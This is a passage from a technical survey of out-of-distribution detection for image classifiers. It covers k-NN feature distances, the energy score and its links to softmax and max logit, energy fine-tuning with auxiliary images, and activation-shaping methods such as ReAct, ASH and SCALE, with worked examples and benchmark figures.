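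On ImageNet with ordinary training, k-NN's lead in FPR95 comes from a single OOD set. On textures, its FPR95 was 11%, compared with 54% for the energy score, which uses only the logits. The energy score did better on the other three sets and had a higher average AUROC, 0.86 compared with 0.84. k-NN has a clear advantage on ImageNet only after contrastive training, which is a different way to train the classifier, so someone who already has an ordinarily trained classifier should not expect the FPR95 of 38% reached that way.

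Some of k-NN's lead over the Mahalanobis distance could come from scaling the features, since the original Mahalanobis score uses unscaled ones. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, scaled the features for both scores. On a CIFAR-100 network with ordinary training, k-NN still had an FPR95 of 47%, compared with 57% for Mahalanobis, so scaling doesn't explain the whole lead.

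### Choosing k

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they stored only 1% of the ImageNet images, the best k fell to 10, so k should grow or shrink with the size of the stored set. In each case k was smaller than the average number of images per class, which agrees with the worked example, where the score stopped working once k exceeded the cluster size. A k of 50 is too large for a class with only 25 training images, as in Inkawhich's radar experiment.

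The best k also depends on the data. In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Bukhsh and Saeed, 2022), k was 100 for a network that recognizes six kinds of human sound, such as coughs and sneezes, and 5 for one that recognizes 31 spoken keywords. Ghosal and colleagues chose k using images of random noise instead of real OOD data, which gave k = 20 on CIFAR-100. Noise is far-OOD, so a k chosen this way may not suit near-OOD images, but in their tests performance changed little over a moderate range of k.

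### Memory and search time

Storing m features for each of n training images takes n × m × 4 bytes if each number takes 4 bytes. A small sensor data set with 2,000 images and 512 features needs 2,000 × 512 × 4 bytes, or about 4 MB, which fits easily on an onboard processor. ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 2,048 features, needs about 10 GB. The Mahalanobis distance needs only about 1 MB for the sensor data and 25 MB for ImageNet, because it stores just the class means and the inverse covariance.

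The search takes one multiplication per stored number, or about 1 million for the small data set. A ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion to process a photograph 224 pixels wide, so a processor that can run the network can also run the search. Even on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image for k-NN with all training images stored, compared with 7.0 for MSP and 35.8 for the Mahalanobis distance. Approximate search, which skips most of the comparisons, can be used for larger collections but is unnecessary for a few thousand images.

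Storing a random 1% of the ImageNet images, or about 13 per class, cut the memory to about 100 MB and raised FPR95 only slightly, from 38.5% to 39.2%. The network was still trained on all 1.2 million images, so this result doesn't show how a classifier trained on 13 images per class would perform.

Memory also grows with every image added, and retraining the network means recomputing all the stored features. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stored features with a curved subspace fitted to the scaled training features. The score is the reconstruction error, the part of a new image's features that the subspace can't reproduce.

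### Distances in many dimensions

In high-dimensional spaces, the distances between random points become nearly equal. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) derives this from the squared distance between two points, which is a sum of m contributions, one per feature. If the contributions are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distance averages about √(mμ), while its standard deviation stays near σ/(2√μ) however large m becomes. For standard normal features, two random points are about 1.8 apart with two features, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and about 32 apart with 512 features, with a standard deviation of 1. If the 512-feature points are scaled to unit length, they are about 1.41 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.03, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

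Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999) that, under broad conditions, the distances from a query to its nearest and farthest points become almost equal as the dimension grows. In their simulations, 10 to 15 dimensions could be enough. They also described an exception. If the data form clusters and the query falls inside one, that cluster is much closer than all the others. A good classifier produces such clusters, and ideally an ID image falls inside one and an OOD image does not. Within a cluster, though, the closest image is barely closer than the rest, which is another reason not to rely on k = 1.

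The problem is also less severe than one would expect from the number of features. According to *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), embeddings lie on or near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the vectors have entries.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that high dimension still harms the k-NN score. They show that the error in the estimated difference in density between familiar and unfamiliar regions is at most a constant times

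(k/n)^(1/m) + 1/√k

With k = 50 and n = 50,000, the first term is 0.50 for 10 features and 0.987 for 512. With ten times as many images, it would still be 0.982 for 512 features. The constant is unknown, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A larger k raises the first term but lowers the second.

Their remedy, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, changes the last layer during training. Normally this layer computes a class's logit by multiplying each feature by the class's weight for that feature and adding up the products. Now it adds up only the largest products. If the products are 1.2, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.1 and the layer keeps two, the logit is 2.1 instead of 1.9. The network therefore learns to recognize each class from a small set of features, which can differ between classes and images. The k-NN score then works as before, on all the features of the retrained network.

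On CIFAR-100, keeping a quarter of the products lowered FPR95 from 47% to 31% for a DenseNet with 342 features, and accuracy stayed at about 75%. Keeping only 5% was worse for the DenseNet but best for a ResNet-50, where FPR95 fell from 53% to 46%. With CIFAR-100 images as near-OOD data for a CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 fell from 58% to 50%.

Keeping a random quarter of the products also helped, with an FPR95 of 42%, while keeping the smallest ones raised it to 64%. Which features the network relies on therefore matters more than how many. Because retraining changes the features, the improvement doesn't prove that poor distance contrast was the original problem. The need for retraining also means the method is not post-hoc.

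A post-hoc alternative is to project the features onto the directions with the most variance before the search. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tried this on a network that outlines organs in CT scans. AUROC was 0.95 with 256 directions, 0.75 with four, and 0.94 with two, which took a third of the computing time. These results are too erratic to be more than weak evidence for any particular number of directions. Discarding low-variance directions can also remove the signal that identifies far-OOD images, as happened with the house numbers.

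### Duplicate and mislabeled training images

Duplicates in the stored set reduce the number of distinct images among the k nearest neighbors. If the set holds three copies of every image, k = 3 gives the same score as k = 1 without the copies. Near-duplicates have almost the same effect. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found that eight of the ten training images nearest to one ImageNet photograph of a loudspeaker showed the same speaker setup. Neighboring views of an MSTAR vehicle are also nearly identical, so the five nearest images may span only a narrow range of viewing angles.

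The threshold comes out too low if the images used to set it have duplicates among the stored images, because their distances are too small. The detector then flags too many new ID images. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates, mostly in the training set. Duplicates at these rates do little harm. If a tenth of the images have them, a threshold that accepts 95% of all images still accepts about 94.4% of those without duplicates. A random split of MSTAR's near-identical views, however, could make the threshold far too low.

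The k-NN distance ignores labels, but wrong labels still affect it through the features that the network learns. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with real annotation mistakes and reported the best network for each score. The AUROC of k-NN fell from 0.94 with clean labels to 0.90 with 9% wrong labels and 0.86 with 40%. The AUROC of MSP fell from 0.91 to 0.85 and 0.82. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) includes a k-NN variant that searches only the training images of the predicted class. Labels matter more in this variant because a mislabeled image can be a close neighbor in a class where it doesn't belong.

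A training image that belongs to none of the classes, such as an eleventh vehicle type labeled as one of the ten, harms detection more directly. Like the lone vector at 90°, it makes similar OOD images look familiar when k = 1. A larger k protects against this unless there are k or more such images. An operator can easily trace these mistakes by looking up the training images closest to any accepted input, as Bukhsh and Saeed suggest for sound recordings.

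## Computing the energy score from a classifier's outputs

The energy score needs only the logits of the new image, unlike the Mahalanobis and k-NN distances. Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed it as a direct replacement for MSP in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020).

### From logits to an energy

The name comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a state of low energy. If each class i has an energy Eᵢ, the Gibbs distribution turns these energies into probabilities:

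pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/T)

Here Σⱼ means the sum over all classes, and T is a temperature that evens out the probabilities as it rises. With Eᵢ = −aᵢ and T = 1, this is the ordinary softmax, so a class with a large logit has a low energy. Physicists combine the energies of all the states into one number, the free energy, by taking the logarithm of the denominator and multiplying it by −T. The energy score is the free energy of the logits:

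E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ/T)

For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials add up to 58.3, whose logarithm is 4.07, so the energy at T = 1 is −4.07. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves MSP at 0.936 but raises the energy to 5.93. Higher energy indicates that an input is less like the training data, so the energy can serve as an OOD score without a sign change, although Liu and colleagues threshold −E(x).

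An energy of zero has no special meaning. If all C logits are 0, the energy is −log C, so a threshold chosen for a ten-class network does not transfer to a three-class one. Computing exp(a) overflows 32-bit floating-point numbers when the logit a exceeds about 88. Numerical libraries avoid this by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating, then adding it back after taking the logarithm.

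The temperature controls how much the smaller logits count. As T approaches zero, −E(x) approaches the largest logit, which is 4 in the example. At T = 2, −E(x) is 4.61. At very high temperatures, it is close to T · log C plus the average logit. Since T · log C is the same for every image, the score then ranks images by their average logit, which is a poor indicator of whether any one class fits. When Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000 on a CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 got worse, so they recommend T = 1, which removes the need to tune the temperature.

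### What softmax discards

The logarithm of MSP is the largest logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. At T = 1, that logarithm is −E(x), so

log MSP = aₘₐₓ + E(x)

In the example, 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, which is the logarithm of 0.936. Familiar images tend to have a large aₘₐₓ and a strongly negative energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. The sum reflects how far the largest logit exceeds the others.

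Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave them nearly identical MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Rearranging the equation gives their largest logits, about 11.19 and 7.10, so the largest logit separates this pair as well as the energy does. A single pair of images illustrates the formula but doesn't show how often energy helps.

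The two scores also respond in opposite ways to a strong second class.

| Logits | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0 | −8.00 | 0.999 |
| 8, 8, 0 | −8.69 | 0.50 |

The image with two strong classes scores as more familiar under energy and much less familiar under MSP. MSP is more useful if the image shows an unknown vehicle that resembles two known ones, while energy is more useful if it shows a known vehicle that the network confuses with another.

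*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama et al., 2025) attributes the difference to the smaller logits, which add to the evidence that an input is familiar in the energy score and subtract from it in MSP. Which score worked better depended on the network. Among three networks trained on ImageNet, MSP had the lowest FPR95 on a ResNet-50d (78%, compared with 86% for energy), and energy had the lowest on a MobileNetV3 (64%, compared with 75% for MSP). On a Swin transformer, the largest logit alone was best, narrowly ahead of energy.

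### Energy compared with the largest logit

The maximum-logit score is simply −aₘₐₓ. A sum of C exponentials is larger than its largest term and at most C times as large, which gives the bound that Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use to explain why the two scores behave alike. At T = 1,

aₘₐₓ < −E(x) ≤ aₘₐₓ + log C

| Classes | Largest possible gap, log C |
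|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 |

The gap reaches log C only if all the logits are equal. By the equation for log MSP, the gap is exactly −log MSP, so at an MSP of 0.9 it is 0.11 regardless of the number of classes. With a large label set, many weak logits can matter together. With 1,000 classes, 999 logits of 0 contribute as much to the sum as one logit of 6.9, while with five classes, four logits of 0 contribute as much as one logit of 1.4.

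For a classifier of five vehicle types, energy and maximum logit can therefore order two images differently only if their largest logits are within 1.6 of each other. The largest logits in Liu and colleagues' pair were 4.1 apart. With five classes, the choice between the two scores hardly matters unless all the network's logits are within one or two units of each other. Choosing one of them over MSP can still matter.

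With ten or even a hundred classes, the energy score and the maximum logit differ little in practice. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 0.900 for energy and 0.899 for maximum logit, and on CIFAR-100 the two averages agree to three decimal places.

They also share a weakness. Guarrera and colleagues plotted the largest logit for each predicted class and found systematically higher values for some classes than others, so a single threshold causes many false alarms in some classes and few in others. They propose a separate threshold for each class, which requires enough held-out images of every class. *TriScore* (2026) instead adjusts each logit by subtracting its average over a set of ID images, then computes the energy.

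### Whether energy measures density

Liu and colleagues describe the energy as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the images, so that a high energy would mean a rare kind of image. The idea comes from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They define a joint density of images and classes as p(x, y) = exp(a_y)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the total equal one. Summing over the classes gives

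log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

Z is the same for every image, so ranking images by energy is the same as ranking them by this p(x). But the logits define this density, and it won't necessarily resemble the density of the training images unless training makes it.

Ordinary training with cross-entropy loss doesn't determine the energy. Adding any function of the image, c(x), to every logit changes the energy by −c(x) but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The loss is also unchanged, because it is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If c(x) is the original energy, the new logits are the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, and the classifier makes the same predictions with the same loss, but its energy is zero for every image.

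Grathwohl and colleagues used this freedom to add a second training term, which raises the density of the training images relative to images sampled from the model. Without a term like this, a threshold on the energy relies on regularities that training happens to produce, as Marín (2026) argues in *ZeroPoint*.

Liu and colleagues' case is that ordinary training does push the energy of the training images down. A training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and the correct class usually dominates the energy. This can be checked. If a small step of gradient descent acts directly on the logits, the energy falls in proportion to

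p_y − Σᵢ pᵢ²

where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. This is never negative when the correct class has the highest probability. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, with the first class correct, it is 0.085. If the network instead gives the correct class 0.1 and the others 0.8 and 0.1, it is −0.56, and the energy rises. The argument therefore holds for the training images that the network classifies correctly, which by the end of training are usually most of them. It doesn't say what happens to the energy of other images.

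Common training practice also makes c(x) much less arbitrary. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits sums to zero across the classes, so under ordinary gradient descent the loss never changes the sum of the last layer's class weights. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pulls this sum toward zero. After a long training run, the average logit is therefore nearly the same for every image, and the energy equals the average of log pᵢ over all the classes, apart from a constant. The full set of softmax probabilities then still contains the information in the energy, but MSP loses it by keeping only the largest probability. Networks trained briefly, or with little weight decay, may keep more of the arbitrary offset.

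Even a fixed offset does not make the energy a density. The Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance shows what is missing. If the features z and the logits follow that model, with shared covariance S, then

−log p(z) = E(x) + ½ zᵀS⁻¹z + constant

The energy lacks the term that cancels in the softmax. Doubling a feature vector roughly doubles its logits, which lowers the energy if the largest logit is well above zero. But a very long feature vector is extremely improbable under the Gaussian model, so an image with such a vector can look in-distribution by its energy and far out-of-distribution by its Mahalanobis distance.

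*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives a score from the Gaussian model that does match the log-likelihood if the features are Gaussian. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, change the training instead. They write that an ordinary classifier does not explicitly estimate the density (Li is also an author of the energy paper). They train a network with unit-length features and model each class as a cluster around its own direction, with the same spread for every class. If the features follow that model, the energy equals minus the log density, up to scale and a constant.

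The energy score often works anyway. On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, replacing MSP with energy lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers. On ImageNet, Burapacheep and Li measured a far-OOD AUROC of 0.90 for energy and 0.85 for MSP, but both scored 0.80 on the near-OOD images of NINCO.

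Density is probably not the reason for these gains. Grathwohl and colleagues trained their network as a density model, and its log p(x) separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.67. The energy of Liu and colleagues' ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.91. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but Glow, a generative model that learns the density of images directly, did far worse than either. Its AUROC on the same pair was 0.05, because it almost always gave SVHN images a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

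The energy makes more sense as a measure of how strongly the network responds to an image. Familiar images usually produce stronger responses, consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that in-distribution images had longer feature vectors. The score fails when an unfamiliar image also produces a strong response, a problem ReAct addresses by clipping large features.

### Fine-tuning with auxiliary images

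Liu and colleagues also propose training the network to separate the energies, using a large collection of auxiliary images that stand in for OOD data. This is no longer a post-hoc method. It adds two penalties to the cross-entropy loss:

- for each ID image, max(0, E(x) − mᵢₙ)²
- for each auxiliary image, max(0, mₒᵤₜ − E(x))²

An ID image is penalized only when its energy is above the margin mᵢₙ, and an auxiliary image only when its energy is below mₒᵤₜ. With the margins chosen for CIFAR-10, mᵢₙ = −23 and mₒᵤₜ = −5, an ID image with an energy of −11.19 has a penalty of 11.81² = 139, while an auxiliary image at −7.11 has a penalty of 2.11² = 4.5. Reimplementations should use the margins in the paper's appendix, because the main text swaps the candidate values for mᵢₙ and mₒᵤₜ.

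Liu and colleagues took the auxiliary images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, and removed those that also appear in CIFAR. Ten passes through the training data took about six minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives the average FPR95 over six OOD sets. It includes Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that uses the same auxiliary images but trains the network to spread its softmax probabilities for those images evenly over the classes.

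| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51% | 80% |
| Energy | 33% | 74% |
| Outlier Exposure | 9% | 58% |
| Energy with fine-tuning | 3% | 48% |

Classification accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network only once, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what this training aims for. Suppose that an image x could have come from either collection, and that p is the probability that it is an ID image. For energies between the margins, its expected penalty is

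p · (E − mᵢₙ)² + (1 − p) · (mₒᵤₜ − E)²

Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives the best energy:

E = p · mᵢₙ + (1 − p) · mₒᵤₜ

With margins of −23 and −5, the best energy is −21.2 for p = 0.9 and −14 for p = 0.5. The best energy depends only on p and falls steadily as p rises, so it ranks images exactly as an ideal binary classifier separating ID from auxiliary images would. The cross-entropy loss doesn't interfere, because adding the same number to every logit can move the energy to its best value without changing any class probability. This freedom to shift the logits, which fine-tuning uses, also undermines the density claim.

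The proof applies to an ideal network with unlimited data, but experiments roughly agree with it. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared energy fine-tuning with a binary classifier trained as an extra output of the class network. Both methods used OpenImages, a different photo collection, as the auxiliary set. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 over seven OOD sets was 18.6% for energy and 19.6% for the binary output, compared with 53% for MSP on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the binary output was slightly better, at 32% compared with 36% for energy.

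Energy fine-tuning depends heavily on the auxiliary images. With OpenImages, it made near-OOD detection worse. A CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100 images had an FPR95 of 66% after energy fine-tuning, compared with 60% for MSP without it. With the two data sets swapped, the figures were 93% and 81%. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network had an FPR95 of only 30% on CIFAR-100 images, but its auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which both CIFAR sets were drawn. The collection's creators have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures.

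Bitterwolf and colleagues also warn about irrelevant differences between the collections. If the auxiliary images were resized by a different method, for example, a network can learn to separate the two sets perfectly from the resizing artifacts alone and then fail on new OOD images. The same risk applies to radar, because auxiliary images from another sensor or processing chain may differ in resolution and speckle. A network could learn those differences instead of what an unfamiliar vehicle looks like.

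When no suitable auxiliary set exists, Wu and colleagues rotate, blur, cut up or otherwise distort the ID images and train the network to give the distorted versions higher energy. They also object to the fixed margins, because Z changes during training, so a lower energy need not mean a higher density. Their loss uses only the difference between two energies, in which Z cancels. The objection seems less serious than it sounds, since the two-margin loss is meant to train a binary classifier and not to estimate a density. Still, the difference loss helped on CIFAR-100, where average AUROC was 0.80 for energy without fine-tuning, 0.83 with the two margins and distorted images, and 0.88 with the difference loss. On near-OOD images from CIFAR-10, however, the difference loss lowered AUROC from 0.79 to 0.75.

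## Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations before scoring

Activation-shaping methods edit the features, or the step that turns them into logits, to keep strong responses to unfamiliar images from lowering the energy. Papers on these methods usually call the features "activations". Most of the methods take only a few lines of code, but several work well on one network and fail on another.

### Clipping large features

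*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) examined the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet images, all 2,048 features had about the same average and spread. For iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, the averages varied much more from feature to feature, and some were very high. A large feature with a positive class weight raises that class's logit and lowers the energy, so a few such features can make an unfamiliar image score as familiar.

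ReAct limits their influence by clipping:

1. Run a set of ID images through the network and collect all their feature values in one list.
2. Set the clipping level c to the p-th percentile of the list, so that p% of the values lie below it.
3. For a new image, replace every feature above c with c.
4. Compute the logits from the clipped features, using the last layer's usual weights and biases, and compute the energy from those logits.

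The choice of percentile matters. The table shows the results for the ResNet-50, with FPR95 averaged over four OOD sets.

| Percentile p | Clipping level c | FPR95 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | none | 58% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 45% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31% | 73.8% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 42% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 75% | 67.1% |

At p = 90, a tenth of the ID activations exceed c, so clipping alters ID images too. The resulting loss of accuracy can be avoided by using the original logits to classify the images that the detector accepts. Sun and colleagues chose p = 90 using images of random noise instead of real OOD data. The value c = 1.00 is specific to this network. For another network, c must be computed from the percentile of its own activations, which a small data set may estimate poorly.

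ReAct's benefit varies across networks and data sets.

| ID data and network | FPR95, energy | FPR95, with ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58% | 31% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 | 62% | 45% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 72% | 60% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 36% | 33% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The improvement also varies across OOD sets. With the ResNet-50, FPR95 fell from 56% to 20% on iNaturalist, but only from 54% to 47% on textures.

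### How one clip can repair or spoil the order

Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with class weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0) and no biases. An OOD image has the features (0.4, 0.9, 4.0), and an ID image has (1.0, 1.2, 0.9). The OOD image's logits are 0.4 + 0.9 + 4.0 = 5.3 and 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so its energy is −log(exp(5.3) + exp(−0.5)) = −5.30. The ID image's logits are 3.1 and −0.2, which give an energy of −3.14. The OOD image has the lower energy, so the energy score wrongly ranks it as more in-distribution than the ID image.

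Clipping at c = 1 changes the OOD features to (0.4, 0.9, 1.0) and the ID features to (1.0, 1.0, 0.9).

| Image | Energy before clipping | Logits after clipping | Energy after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | −5.30 | 2.3, −0.5 | −2.36 |
| ID | −3.14 | 2.9, 0 | −2.95 |

The order is now correct. But the labels could be swapped, with (0.4, 0.9, 4.0) coming from a known vehicle with one very strong feature and (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) from an unknown vehicle with only moderate ones. The energy would then rank the two vehicles correctly before clipping, and the same clip would make the unknown vehicle look more familiar than the known one. ReAct helps only if extreme features are more common in OOD images than in ID images, which depends on the network.

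### Where the extreme features come from

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalization is one cause. Many convolutional networks apply this step after each layer. It subtracts a feature's average over the training images, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If a feature has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on the training images, and an unfamiliar image raises it to 1.0, the subtraction and division turn it into 8, which means eight standard deviations above the average.

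Batch normalization may cause the extreme features seen on OOD images, because it uses averages and standard deviations stored from the training images. Recomputing these statistics on a batch of OOD images removed the extreme features and raised AUROC on iNaturalist from 0.90 to 0.996, compared with 0.96 for ReAct. This method can't be used as a detector because it requires a batch already known to be OOD. But batch normalization can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained with group or weight normalization, neither of which stores averages of the training images, also had extreme features. ReAct lowered FPR95 from 66% to 52% with group normalization and from 50% to 27% with weight normalization.

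Clipping affects OOD images more than in-distribution images because OOD features vary more and have a longer tail of high values. As a simple model, suppose a feature follows a Gaussian with mean 0.5, with negative values set to zero, and is clipped at c = 1. Clipping lowers the feature's average by 0.04 when the Gaussian's standard deviation is 0.5, and by 0.20 when it is 1.

The argument that lower features produce lower logits also assumes that the weights of each class have a positive sum. Adding a large enough constant to every weight makes these sums positive without changing the softmax probabilities, so Sun and colleagues consider the assumption harmless. But this shifts all the logits by the same amount, which changes the energy. They did not impose the condition in their main experiments, so the evidence for ReAct is the measured improvement rather than the proof.

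### Pruning weights, pruning features and rescaling

*VRA* (2023) extends ReAct by suppressing unusually low features as well as high ones and amplifying those in between. DICE edits the last layer instead of the features. It measures how much each weight contributes to its class's logit on ID images, keeps the weights that contribute most, and sets the rest to zero. Ghosal and colleagues' Subspace Nearest Neighbor also keeps only the largest contributions, but during training.

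ASH needs no training data. It sets all features below a percentile of the image's *own* features to zero. In the simplest version, ASH-P, the surviving features keep their values. ASH-B gives them all one common value, and ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where

r = Q / Qₚ

SCALE multiplies all of an image's features by exp(r) and prunes none. Here r = Q/Qₚ, where Q is the sum of all the features and Qₚ is the sum of those above the percentile.

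Logit scaling leaves the features unchanged and multiplies the logits by r². Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) proposed it in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, partly because editing features can reduce accuracy. Logit scaling avoids this because multiplying every logit by the same positive number can't change the predicted class.

| Method | Operation | Assumption | Setting to tune |
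|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | clips features at c | OOD images produce more extreme features | percentile that sets c |
| DICE | zeroes most last-layer weights | a few weights carry the evidence for each class, and the rest add noise | share of weights to keep |
| ASH | zeroes an image's lower features, and may rescale the rest | the highest features carry the useful information | percentile below which to prune |
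| SCALE | multiplies all features by exp(r) | r is larger for ID images | percentile in Qₚ |
| Logit scaling | multiplies all logits by r² | r is larger for ID images | share of features counted in Qₚ |

The ratio r measures how evenly an image's total activation is spread over its features. In the worked example, if only the largest of the three features counts toward Qₚ, r is 5.3/4.0 = 1.33 for the OOD image and 3.1/1.2 = 2.58 for the ID image.

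| Method | Energy, OOD image | Energy, ID image | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −5.30 | −3.14 | wrong |
| ASH-P | −4.02 | −1.29 | wrong |
| ASH-S | −15.05 | −15.89 | correct |
| SCALE | −19.94 | −41.05 | correct |
| Logit scaling | −9.30 | −20.69 | correct |

Pruning alone doesn't help here because it leaves the extreme feature in place and removes most of the ID image's activation. Rescaling corrects the order of the energies because the ID image's features are more even. The new energies are on different scales, so each method needs its own threshold. Swapping the labels would again make the correct results wrong.

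Rescaling also makes the energy behave more like the maximum logit. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured what share of −E(x) comes from the largest logit. On a ResNet-50, scaling raised this share from 98% to nearly 100% for ID images and from 92% to 99.9% for OOD images.

These methods greatly reduce errors on some networks. Djurisic and colleagues compared them on DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, averaging FPR95 over six far-OOD datasets.

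| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 27% | 68% |
| DICE | 21% | 50% |
| ASH-S | 15% | 41% |
| SCALE | 13% | 39% |
| Logit scaling | 12% | 38% |

### Whether scaling should beat pruning

SCALE comes with a mathematical argument that scaling helps detection and pruning hurts it. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, restate it and test it. The argument models the features as Gaussians with negative values set to zero. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian. If

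μ/σ for ID images > μ/σ for OOD images

then for some percentile the highest features make up a smaller share of the total in ID images than in OOD images. A smaller share means a larger r, so scaling raises the logits of ID images more. Pruning does the opposite, since it removes everything except the highest features and so takes a larger share away from ID images. In the worked example, the highest feature makes up 39% of the ID image's total and 75% of the OOD image's, so pruning removes 61% of the first and 25% of the second. If the inequality points the other way, so do both conclusions.

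Guglielmo and Masana checked the inequality in the four main setups of the OpenOOD benchmark. These use ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), and a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet. The inequality failed in three setups. In those three, the highest features made up a larger share of the total in ID images than in OOD images at most percentiles, so by SCALE's argument, pruning should work better than scaling.

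This is a bigger problem for the proof than for the method. With the percentile tuned for each method, SCALE had a higher AUROC than ASH-P in three of the four setups, so scaling beat pruning in at least two setups where the inequality failed. The exception was CIFAR-10, where SCALE had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.90 for plain energy without rescaling.

Sorting each image's features by size suggests why. The highest features were stronger in OOD images than in ID images on the ImageNet ResNet-50, as ReAct assumes, but weaker on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, as in the worked example with the labels swapped. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 ResNet-18s followed the CIFAR-10 pattern on average, so Guglielmo and Masana suspect that the direction of the difference depends more on the network than on the data.

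SCALE's results can differ even between networks with the same architecture and training data. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) applied SCALE to another ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and average FPR95 over six far-OOD sets, including house numbers and textures, fell from 36% to 22%. With the OpenOOD network, Kim and colleagues found that SCALE lowered AUROC from 0.91 to 0.85 for house numbers and from 0.88 to 0.83 for textures. The papers may have processed the images or tuned the percentile differently, but the details of training probably matter too. A good published result for an architecture is therefore weak evidence about a newly trained network of the same type.

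### Keeping the order of the features but not their values

Guglielmo and Masana's alternative, Ranked Activation Shift, replaces every feature according to its rank, so it doesn't need to decide which features are too large. It first sorts the features of each ID image from largest to smallest and averages the sorted lists position by position. The first entry of the resulting reference profile is the average largest feature, the second is the average second-largest, and so on. For a new image, the method replaces the largest feature with the first entry of the profile, the second-largest with the second, and so on. It then computes the logits and the energy as usual.

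If the profile is (1.3, 1.0, 0.6), the vector (0.4, 0.9, 4.0) becomes (0.6, 1.0, 1.3). Every image ends up with the same values in a different order, so all feature vectors have the same norm. The score then depends only on which features are strongest and how well they match the class weights.

The table compares FPR95 averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets. SCALE used a percentile tuned on OOD images, whereas Ranked Activation Shift has no setting to tune.

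| ID data and network | Energy | SCALE | Ranked Activation Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48% | 72% | 40% |
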